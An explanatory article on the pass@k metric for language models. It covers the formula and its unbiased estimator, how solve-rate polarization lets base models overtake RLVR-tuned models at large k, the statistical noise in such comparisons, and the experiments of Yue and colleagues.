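# Why Pass@k Can Reverse Conclusions About Model Improvement, and the Case for Reporting Base Models

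## Pass@k, base models and post-training

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem, sampled independently from a language model, is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. When k is 1, it equals average accuracy. Researchers first used it for code generation, where a test suite makes it easy to find which of many attempts work, and later for mathematics and other fields where a machine can check the answer.

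Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions or reason through hard problems. After the further training, a model can be more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems than its predecessor when both get several hundred attempts at each. Whether the training improved the model therefore depends partly on k, the number of attempts counted.

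### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. On hard problems the text usually includes a chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer, so a single answer can take thousands of draws. Two runs on the same prompt can diverge at any draw. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that, in code, the difference may be one renamed variable or an entirely different algorithm.

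Temperature controls how much a model's samples vary. The model computes a score z for each token, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become 67% and 33%. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs produce the same answer and extra attempts can't raise pass@k.

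The best temperature therefore depends on k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a range of temperatures on a 679-million-parameter model that writes Python. A temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1, and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. A pass@k score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

### Base models and tuned models

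A base model is a language model that has gone through pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token, but not instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It continues the text it is given, so it may answer a question or may produce other text that resembles what follows such questions on the web. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining, and a tuned model is any model that has gone through it.

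Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. Distillation is similar, but a stronger model writes the responses. For reasoning models, these responses are long chains of thought, whereas ordinary instruction data has short replies (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at problems, without worked solutions to imitate. The model attempts each problem several times. A checker, usually a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests on code, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes correct attempts more probable and incorrect ones less so. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues used batches of 128 problems with eight attempts at each. The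 name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe that replaced the learned reward model used in earlier reinforcement learning with a checking function. Because the reward is 1 or 0, its expected value is the probability that one attempt succeeds, so RLVR in its plain form trains for pass@1 on the training problems.

Developers rarely use one of these methods alone. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, added 100 billion tokens of selected material in a phase called midtraining, and finished the base model with a stage on long documents. It then produced a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then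 RLVR. It also released a variant, RL-Zero, in which RLVR starts directly from the base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek also started reinforcement learning directly from a base model to make R1-Zero, but found that its output was hard to read and often mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the longer pipeline the company then used for R1, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, reinforcement learning, another round of supervised fine-tuning on selected samples, and a second stage of reinforcement learning. Leading commercial models go through many such rounds, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

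This makes "before training" ambiguous, because the starting checkpoint, the model from which a given round of tuning began, may itself be heavily tuned. Comparing Olmo 3 Think with the checkpoint just before RLVR measures the effect of only the last round, while comparing it with Olmo 3 Base measures the effect of all three.

A "base" model may already have been trained on instruction data and thinking traces. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included both in midtraining to prepare their model for post-training. Outsiders also cannot always get the base model. Alibaba, for example, has not released a base version of Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, could follow those changes stage by stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus because their developers had released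 the intermediate checkpoints.

### The definition, problem by problem

Call p the solve rate, the probability that one sampled answer from a given model to a given problem is correct. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent attempts all start afresh from the same prompt, with no sight of one another, so k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single problem, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

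A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these values over its problems. Chen and colleagues show three programming tasks and the solve rate of Codex, their 12-billion-parameter code model, on each. Putting those rates into the formula gives the following pass@k values.

| Task | pass@1 (solve rate) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
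| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Decode a string with its letters cycled in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Extra attempts help a great deal on the hard tasks but not on the easy one. Pass@k also has to be computed for each task before averaging. Putting the average solve rate of 0.358 into the formula would give a pass@10 of 0.988, far above the correct 0.631, because an easy first task doesn't make the third task any easier.

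### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

Nobody knows p exactly. An evaluator could sample k answers to each problem and record whether any is correct, but the result would vary a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead sampled n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counted the number c that were correct. They used 200 answers for values of k up to 100. Their estimate for one problem is

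1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

Suppose 2 of 20 answers are correct and k is 5. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five answers, 8,568 contain only wrong answers, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447.

A shorter calculation, the plug-in formula, puts the observed solve rate into the definition, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, but it underestimates pass@k on average. With 2 correct answers out of 20, it gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410, which would be right if the true solve rate, p, were exactly 0.1. But 0.1 is only an estimate, and the same model might get none right in its next twenty answers, or four. The curve of pass@5 against p flattens as p rises, so unlucky batches lower the result by more than lucky ones raise it. For a model whose true solve rate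 is 0.1, the plug-in formula averages about 0.378 over batches of 20, while the true pass@5 is 0.410.

The estimator built on sets of five has no such bias. Any five of the twenty answers, picked without looking at the results, are equivalent to five independent attempts, so the share of sets with a success averages the true pass@5 over many batches. Chen and colleagues prove this by treating c as a binomial count and summing over its possible values, which gives exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. They also found that the plug-in formula still underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k. With that formula, a model can score higher than another merely because someone sampled it more often.

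The pass@k formula is valid only if n counts complete, independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe benchmark code that sets n to the number of unit tests run on a single submission from an AI programming agent. A submission that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, though neither submission is a working program.

### From code to other fields

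The idea slightly predates the name pass@k. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line pseudocode into C++ and reported its "success rate at B", the share of programs it got right within B trials. A budget of 100 trials raised that share from 25.6% to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, credited this work, wrote the measure as pass@k and supplied the unbiased estimator. They also released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Codex-S, a version further tuned on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% and 77.5%. The tuning improved the score at both k=1 and k=100, so the two values of k led to the same conclusion.

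Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) extended repeated sampling well beyond short programs in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and up to 250 on real software bugs. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, which for code is the same as pass@k. Coverage kept rising with more samples for most of the models they tried. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On the software bugs, a DeepSeek coding model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result.

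Brown and colleagues treated this as a way to get more out of a finished model by using more computation. Yue and colleagues instead applied the measure to every kind of task with a checkable answer and took its value at large k as the limit of what a model can solve. On that basis, they reported that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions.

### Other ways to score several attempts

Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct answer once it exists. Chen and colleagues describe this as an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance. Other measures drop that assumption or ask for more than one success:

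- Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the commonest final answer among the samples and scores only that.
- Best-of-n with a selector returns the sample that a reward model or other scoring method ranks highest, which may be wrong even when a correct one is in the pile.
- Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

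Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of a selected answer. Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of competition mathematics problems, and its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples. Over the same range, the biggest gain from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples counts fully towards coverage but will never win a vote. High coverage is a practical gain when a reliable checker is available at the time of use, as with proofs. Without one, users may not benefit from it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that evaluators should report the whole procedure, including the selection rule and the budget, because the score depends on all of it.

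Pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, so it falls as k grows, while pass@k rises. With 2 correct answers out of 20, the estimate of pass@2 is 0.195 and that of pass^2 is 0.005. The two measures can also rank models differently, even with few samples. In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave agents three runs at each of 323 tasks in simulated consumer and office software. GPT-5.5 beat Opus-4.8 on average success, 72.0% to 68.8%, and on tasks solved in all three runs, 57.6% to 50.8%, but trailed on tasks solved at least once, 83.0% to 84.3%. All three comparisons use the same runs, though the last gap is only about four tasks, too few to support a strong conclusion.

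### What "improved" usually means

When developers call a tuned model better, they usually mean that its pass@1 went up. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its base model, which raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek also used pass@1 to compare training methods. On the same exam, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% and one trained by large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, so DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for smaller models.

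These differences are large, and they may be all that matters to someone who will ask a question only once. But they are measurements at one value of k, against one baseline, on one kind of problem. The conclusion that a model improved might change with a hundred attempts per problem, a different starting checkpoint, or problems from another field.

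## How the ranking of two models can change with the number of attempts

Because pass@k averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over a benchmark's problems, it depends on the whole distribution of a model's solve rates, except at k = 1, where only their mean matters. Two models with the same mean therefore tie on pass@1, however they spread their successes. For k = 2 the average works out to

pass@2 = 2m − m² − v

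where m is the mean of the solve rates and v is their variance. If two models have equal pass@1, the one with the more uneven solve rates has the lower pass@2. Each further attempt brings in another feature of the distribution (pass@3 also depends on the average of p³, and so on).

At larger k, a given rise in solve rate also adds more to pass@k on a problem the model rarely solves than on one it usually solves. Raising a solve rate from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.57 to that problem's pass@8, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds almost nothing, though both changes add 0.1 to its pass@1. *Beyond Validation Loss*, a 2026 study of robot control, describes the same effect in a robot learning a threading task from demonstrations. The study ran each version of the robot's policy 32 times from each of 500 starting conditions. Late in training, more conditions had no successes and more had many. This was supervised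 training, so solve rates can polarize without reinforcement learning.

### A reversal in ten problems

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.1. The tuned model solves six with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four. In the last column of the table, the tuned model instead solves those four with probability 0.02.

| k | Base model | Tuned model, 0 on four problems | Tuned model, 0.02 on four problems |
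|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.600 | 0.660 |
| 9 | 0.613 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 11 | 0.686 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| 30 | 0.958 | 0.600 | 0.782 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.890 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.998 |

The first tuned model is more than five times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt. It still leads at k = 8, but trails from k = 9 onwards because its score can't rise above 0.6.

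Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how much pass@k changes on a single problem when training makes the model either always solve it or always fail it. If the base model's solve rate on the problem is w, pass@k rises by (1 − w)^k in the first case and falls by 1 − (1 − w)^k in the second. With w = 0.1 and k = 1, the gain is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, so one problem gained offsets nine lost. At k = 64, the gain is about 0.001 and the loss is about 0.999, so it takes more than 800 problems gained to offset one lost.

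The size of the reversal depends heavily on whether the solve rate on the four bad problems is zero or just low. If the rate is 0.02 instead of zero, the crossover only moves from k = 9 to k = 11. But the base model's lead then peaks at about 18 points near k = 30, falls to 11 points at k = 64 and almost disappears by k = 256. An evaluator would therefore report a substantial loss of coverage at 64 attempts but practically none at 256.

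Real problems can behave much like the constructed case. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes two AIME problems, each of which a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Its average accuracy on the pair rose from 10.9% to 41.0%, while the number solved at least once fell from two to one. Chance doesn't explain such differences. If the solve rate after training depended only on the solve rate before it, sampling noise would put about 5% of problems outside a 95% band, but the study found 38% outside it.

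### Cover@τ, the share of problems solved reliably enough

*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems with a solve rate of at least τ. Varying τ shows the whole distribution of solve rates. In the example above, the base model has a Cover@0.05 of 1 and a Cover@0.5 of 0. The first tuned model has 0.6 at both thresholds.

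Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. To see why, take a single problem. The function 1 − (1 − p)^k starts at zero when p is zero, and its slope at any point τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1). Its value at p is therefore the area under that slope from 0 to p:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

Each threshold τ adds to this area only if the problem's solve rate reaches it. Averaging over the benchmark, each threshold counts in proportion to the share of problems that reach it, which is Cover@τ:

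pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 it is flat, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards zero, and its mean, 1/(k + 1), falls from 0.5 at k = 1 to 0.11 at k = 8 and 0.015 at k = 64. At k = 64, 96% of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.05, so a problem that a model solves 10% of the time adds almost as much to the score as one it solves every time.

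This gives another way to find the crossover. The base model's Cover@τ is 0.4 higher than the first tuned model's for thresholds up to 0.1, and 0.6 lower from there to 0.9. At k = 8, 57% of the weight falls below 0.1, and the base model's lead there does not quite outweigh its deficit at higher thresholds. At k = 9, the share rises to 61%, and the lead just outweighs the deficit.

Because the weights are never negative, a model whose Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold also has a pass@k at least as high at every k. So if two models' true pass@k curves cross, their Cover@τ curves must cross too. When a base model overtakes a tuned one, the tuned model must reach some low threshold on fewer problems than the base model does. This supports the explanation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that the reversals reported by Yue and colleagues come from training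 that pushes some solve rates towards 100% and others down.

The dominance condition compares the two models' distributions of solve rates, not their solve rates on each problem, so a model can satisfy it and still do worse than the other on some problems.

Leading on pass@k at every k is also weaker evidence than solving more problems at every reliability threshold. Dragoi and colleagues give an example in which model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, and model A leads at every larger k, but model B solves more problems at any reliability threshold above 50%.

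### What happens at very large k

For any solve rate p above zero, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so pass@k tends to the share of problems with p > 0. If a language model is sampled at a positive temperature and the sampler doesn't cut off unlikely tokens, every token has some probability, and any correct answer that fits within the token limit has some chance of appearing. The limit is then 1 for both base and tuned models, so it doesn't distinguish them.

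Models differ in how fast their pass@k approaches its limit as k grows. A problem with a solve rate of 0.02 takes 35 attempts to reach an even chance of at least one success, while one with a solve rate of 0.0001 takes about 6,900. The hardest problems therefore determine the shape of the curve at large k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how success changes with repeated attempts, using Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling data and a second dataset of attempts to get round chatbots' safety training. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, by the same factor with each extra attempt. The average of this chance over a benchmark often falls much more slowly. For most models, it followed a power law, shrinking in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is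 a constant.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears when the density of solve rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with solve rates around 1/k or lower. The share of problems with solve rates that low is proportional to k^(−b).

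When two models have the same pass@1 of 0.5, their failure rates after many attempts can differ greatly, depending on how many problems each one rarely solves. A model with a solve rate of 0.5 on every problem has about a 5 in 10^20 chance of failing all 64 attempts at a problem. If a model's solve rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average chance of failing all k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 1.5% at k = 64. When two models both follow power laws, the one with the larger exponent b eventually has the higher pass@k, whatever the gap at k = 1, though this may take more attempts than anyone would pay for.

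Not every model has such a tail. Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with every harmful prompt at least once within the sampling budget, and its curve approached 1 faster than any power law.

### Too few samples per problem

The discussion so far assumes that the solve rates are known. In practice, an evaluator estimates them from n samples per problem, and the resulting pass@k estimates are worst at the large values of k where reversals appear.

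When k equals n, there is only one set of k samples to count, so the unbiased estimator scores each problem 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. For a problem whose true pass@8 is 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 with eight samples. Drawing 32 samples reduces it to 0.22, according to the exact variance formula in Milletarì and Kundu (2026), *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. On an exam of 30 such problems, the standard error of the score would fall from 9.1 points to 4.0.

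*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) evaluates a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 30 problems from the HMMT mathematics contest, using three random seeds and eight samples per problem for each seed. Pass@8 was 46.7%, 33.3% and 50.0%, while average accuracy over the same samples was 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%. Many reported differences between models are smaller than this 16.7-point range in pass@8.

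*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends taking at least two to four times as many samples as the largest k. This helps, but estimates are still imprecise on benchmarks with few problems. With 128 samples and k = 32, the paper's worst-case margin of error is ±1.9 points on a 500-problem benchmark and ±7.9 points on a 30-problem one.

When every attempt at a problem fails, the estimator gives a pass@k of 0 at every k, and the usual error estimate, which puts the observed solve rate into the variance formula, is also 0. As Milletarì and Kundu note, neither result shows that the true solve rate is zero. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, a solve rate as high as 2.3% is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% level. For the AIME problem that went from 14 successes to none, the fall is real, since a solve rate of 10.9% would almost never produce 128 failures, but it is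 unknown whether the rate fell to zero or to 1%.

In the ten-problem example, the two tuned models differ by 29 points at k = 64. But with eight samples per problem, the model with a solve rate of 0.02 on the four hard problems would fail every attempt at them about half the time, and an evaluator could not then tell the two models apart on those problems.

Bayesian methods don't treat an unsolved problem as impossible, because they start from a prior, an assumption about which solve rates are plausible, and update it with the observed results. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) do this for average accuracy and attach a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value. They advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. In tests with 11 models and four mathematics contests, rankings by their method stabilized with fewer samples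 than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. However, they took the ranking by average accuracy over 80 trials as the correct one. If a model were worse than another at one attempt but better at eight, a pass@8 ranking that put it first would therefore count as an error, even if pass@8 were measured perfectly.

The prior also matters much more at large k. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, a prior that treats every solve rate as equally likely gives an expected pass@256 of 0.50. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice that puts more weight on extreme solve rates, gives 0.29, and the standard estimator gives 0. The data can't show which is right, so the score on a benchmark with many unsolved problems depends on which one is used.

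### Extrapolating beyond the number of samples

Sampling a model thousands of times per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict pass@k for values of k larger than n, the number of samples drawn per problem. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that solve rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, and fit it to the success counts. They also give more samples to the problems that look hardest, because distinguishing a solve rate of 0.25 from one of 0.75 barely helps predict pass@1000. The model will solve both problems long before 1,000 attempts. When checked against 10,000 real samples per problem, their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

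Such forecasts depend on the assumed distribution. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that success counts from n samples per problem generally can't determine pass@k beyond k = n, even with an unlimited number of problems. If p is the probability of solving a given problem in one attempt, the counts can determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across problems, but pass@k for larger k also depends on the averages of higher powers. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but generally doesn't determine the higher ones.

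They measured the resulting uncertainty on the data of Brown and colleagues. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with 16 samples per problem, the failure rate at k = 1000 could be anywhere between 0.1% and 16.8%, while the rate calculated from all 10,000 samples was 6.7%. With 64 samples, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%. A beta forecast based on 64 samples can still be badly wrong. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct on school mathematics, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at k = 1000, but the true rate was about 0.2%. Almost all of that 0.2% came from one of the 127 problems, which the model had solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts.

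### Too few problems, and why to compare them one by one

Many claims about reasoning models rest on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that pass@1 on the 2024 exam could vary by up to 15 points.

More samples reduce only part of this error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions on the exam. Averaging over more samples reduces prediction noise, but only adding questions reduces data noise. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the difference with 20 simulated tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points,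 but the correct figure for performance on tasks of that kind is 7.3.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Wang averages the difference between the two models' scores on each question. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is about 11 points when comparing overall scores, 8 when pairing the questions, and between 2 and 4 when also averaging over many samples.

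Comparing two models task by task also shows changes that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. On the banking tasks, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The observed success rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Only 46 of the changes were individually significant, and with 104 tests about five would appear significant by chance.

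The same applies at large k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a change in pass@256 is the net result of problems gained and problems lost, so a flat score may conceal both. But chance alone can make a problem look gained or lost. Suppose a problem's solve rate is 0.2% both before and after training, and the model makes 256 attempts each time. There is a 24% chance that it solves the problem only after training, and a 24% chance that it solves it only before. The unchanged problem would therefore appear newly solved or newly lost nearly half the time.

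## Experiments in which the base model overtakes the tuned model

### Early observations

In early 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning could make a model more accurate without widening the range of problems it solved. DeepSeek instruction-tuned a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that the paper introduced. The researchers sampled the model before and after GRPO training, at a temperature of 0.7, on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k.

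Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, but the right one is almost certain to appear in 64 samples. If training swaps the two rates, the right answer usually wins the vote, while pass@64 barely changes. The DeepSeek researchers drew a similar conclusion: training had raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities". They suspected that their own set-up was partly responsible, because they had reused questions from instruction tuning and sampled answers in the ordinary way.

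This comparison was between two tuned models, and it showed no gain rather than a reversal. The reward also came from a learned model that scored each response, so the training was not strictly RLVR.

Later that year, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) compared real base models with their instruction-tuned versions in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. They plotted pass@k for both versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B to motivate the paper's main subject, a search method in which a model drafts many different plans before it writes code. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python tasks, all three base models caught up with or passed their instruct versions once k was large enough. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of harder competition problems, only the DeepSeek base model did. The researchers extended the LiveCodeBench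 curves to 10,000 samples per problem for both versions of the two smaller models.

The effect was therefore common in code but not universal. It also can't be traced to one training method, since an instruct model has usually been through several. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a loss of diversity, because post-training pushes a model towards a single strong response.

Wang and colleagues also found a way to make a lead at large k useful to programmers. Coding problems usually come with a few public tests. They discarded every sampled program that failed these tests, then calculated pass@1 on the rest. The base models' filtered pass@1 was almost always higher than the pass@1 of their instruct versions. However, filtering requires a pool of samples, so it takes much more compute than a single attempt.

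### What Yue and colleagues compared

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made the reversal widely known with an April 2025 study that was later a runner-up for the best paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They tested whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that its base model can't. The study covered three domains and mostly used tuned models that other groups had released.

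| Domain | Models before RLVR | Source of the RLVR models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Pretrained bases: Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
| Code | Already tuned: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
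| Problems with images | Already tuned: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained by Yue and colleagues on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics experiments compare a tuned model with a pretrained base model. For code and image tasks, developers usually start RLVR from an instruction-tuned model because starting from a pretrained base is unstable and works less well, and Yue and colleagues did the same. Their results on those tasks therefore measure the effect of RLVR on a model that was already tuned, and the pretrained model's curve might lie above or below both plotted curves.

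Both models in each pair used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95, and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer (32,000 for the DeepCoder pair). With this top-p, the model chooses each token from just enough of the most likely tokens to make up 95% of the probability. Because it cannot choose any others, pass@k can level off below 1 however large k becomes.

Both models also received the same prompt, usually the one from RLVR training. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples so that they wouldn't affect how a model reasoned. Base models often replied to this prompt with badly formatted text or nonsense. The lack of examples probably held the base models back, especially at k = 1, so it is unlikely to explain their lead at large k.

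They drew 128 samples per problem for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for the two small contests, AMC and AIME. Each sample count was also the largest k on the curve, so the estimates are noisiest at the right-hand end.

### The pass@k curves

The mathematics curves had a similar shape across model families and sizes. The RLVR model led at k = 1, but the base model's curve climbed more steeply, and the two crossed at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points above their base models on the 2024 exam, but the base models overtook them as k increased.

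A histogram of the 7B model's solve rates on Minerva shows why the base model took the lead. After RLVR, more problems had solve rates near 1 and fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more problems also had a rate of 0. The same polarization produces the crossover in the ten-problem example.

On coding problems, Yue and colleagues report that RLVR raised pass@1, but the base model kept improving up to k = 128 while the RLVR model levelled off. They consider this important evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, whereas AIME answers are easier to guess because each is a whole number from a limited range. They found the same pattern on image problems after removing the multiple-choice questions. They also checked the reasoning behind some rare correct answers by hand and judged that most of the problems had at least one sound solution.

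### Coverage during training

Released models show only the end of training, so Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to follow the process. They used GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH, then tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a separate benchmark. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in percent.

| Model | Training problems | Omni-MATH test | MATH500 |
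|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Even on these problems, the model had a net loss in coverage of about 58 out of 2,000 compared with the base model.

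The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 on unseen problems in the Omni-MATH test by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points, but a developer tracking only pass@1 would have seen improvement and kept training.

The final drop on the Omni-MATH test, a net loss of about 43 problems out of 821, is unlikely to be sampling noise. Even if 200 problems had switched between solved and unsolved, each equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard error of about 14 problems, a third of the observed loss. The loss on MATH500 is four problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. All of these figures come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary across runs.

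### Which problems each model solved

Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved at least once, because pass@k shows only the net change. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues published a similar list for LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450. The base model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including 19 that the base model also solved. They describe the RLVR model's solved problems as nearly a subset of the base model's.

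Lists this short are weak evidence by themselves. If the four AIME problems that only one model solved were borderline cases, equally likely to be solved by either model, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. An AIME problem missing from a list may also have a nonzero solve rate, as high as about 0.3%. The lists are stronger evidence because they agree with the curves on larger benchmarks.

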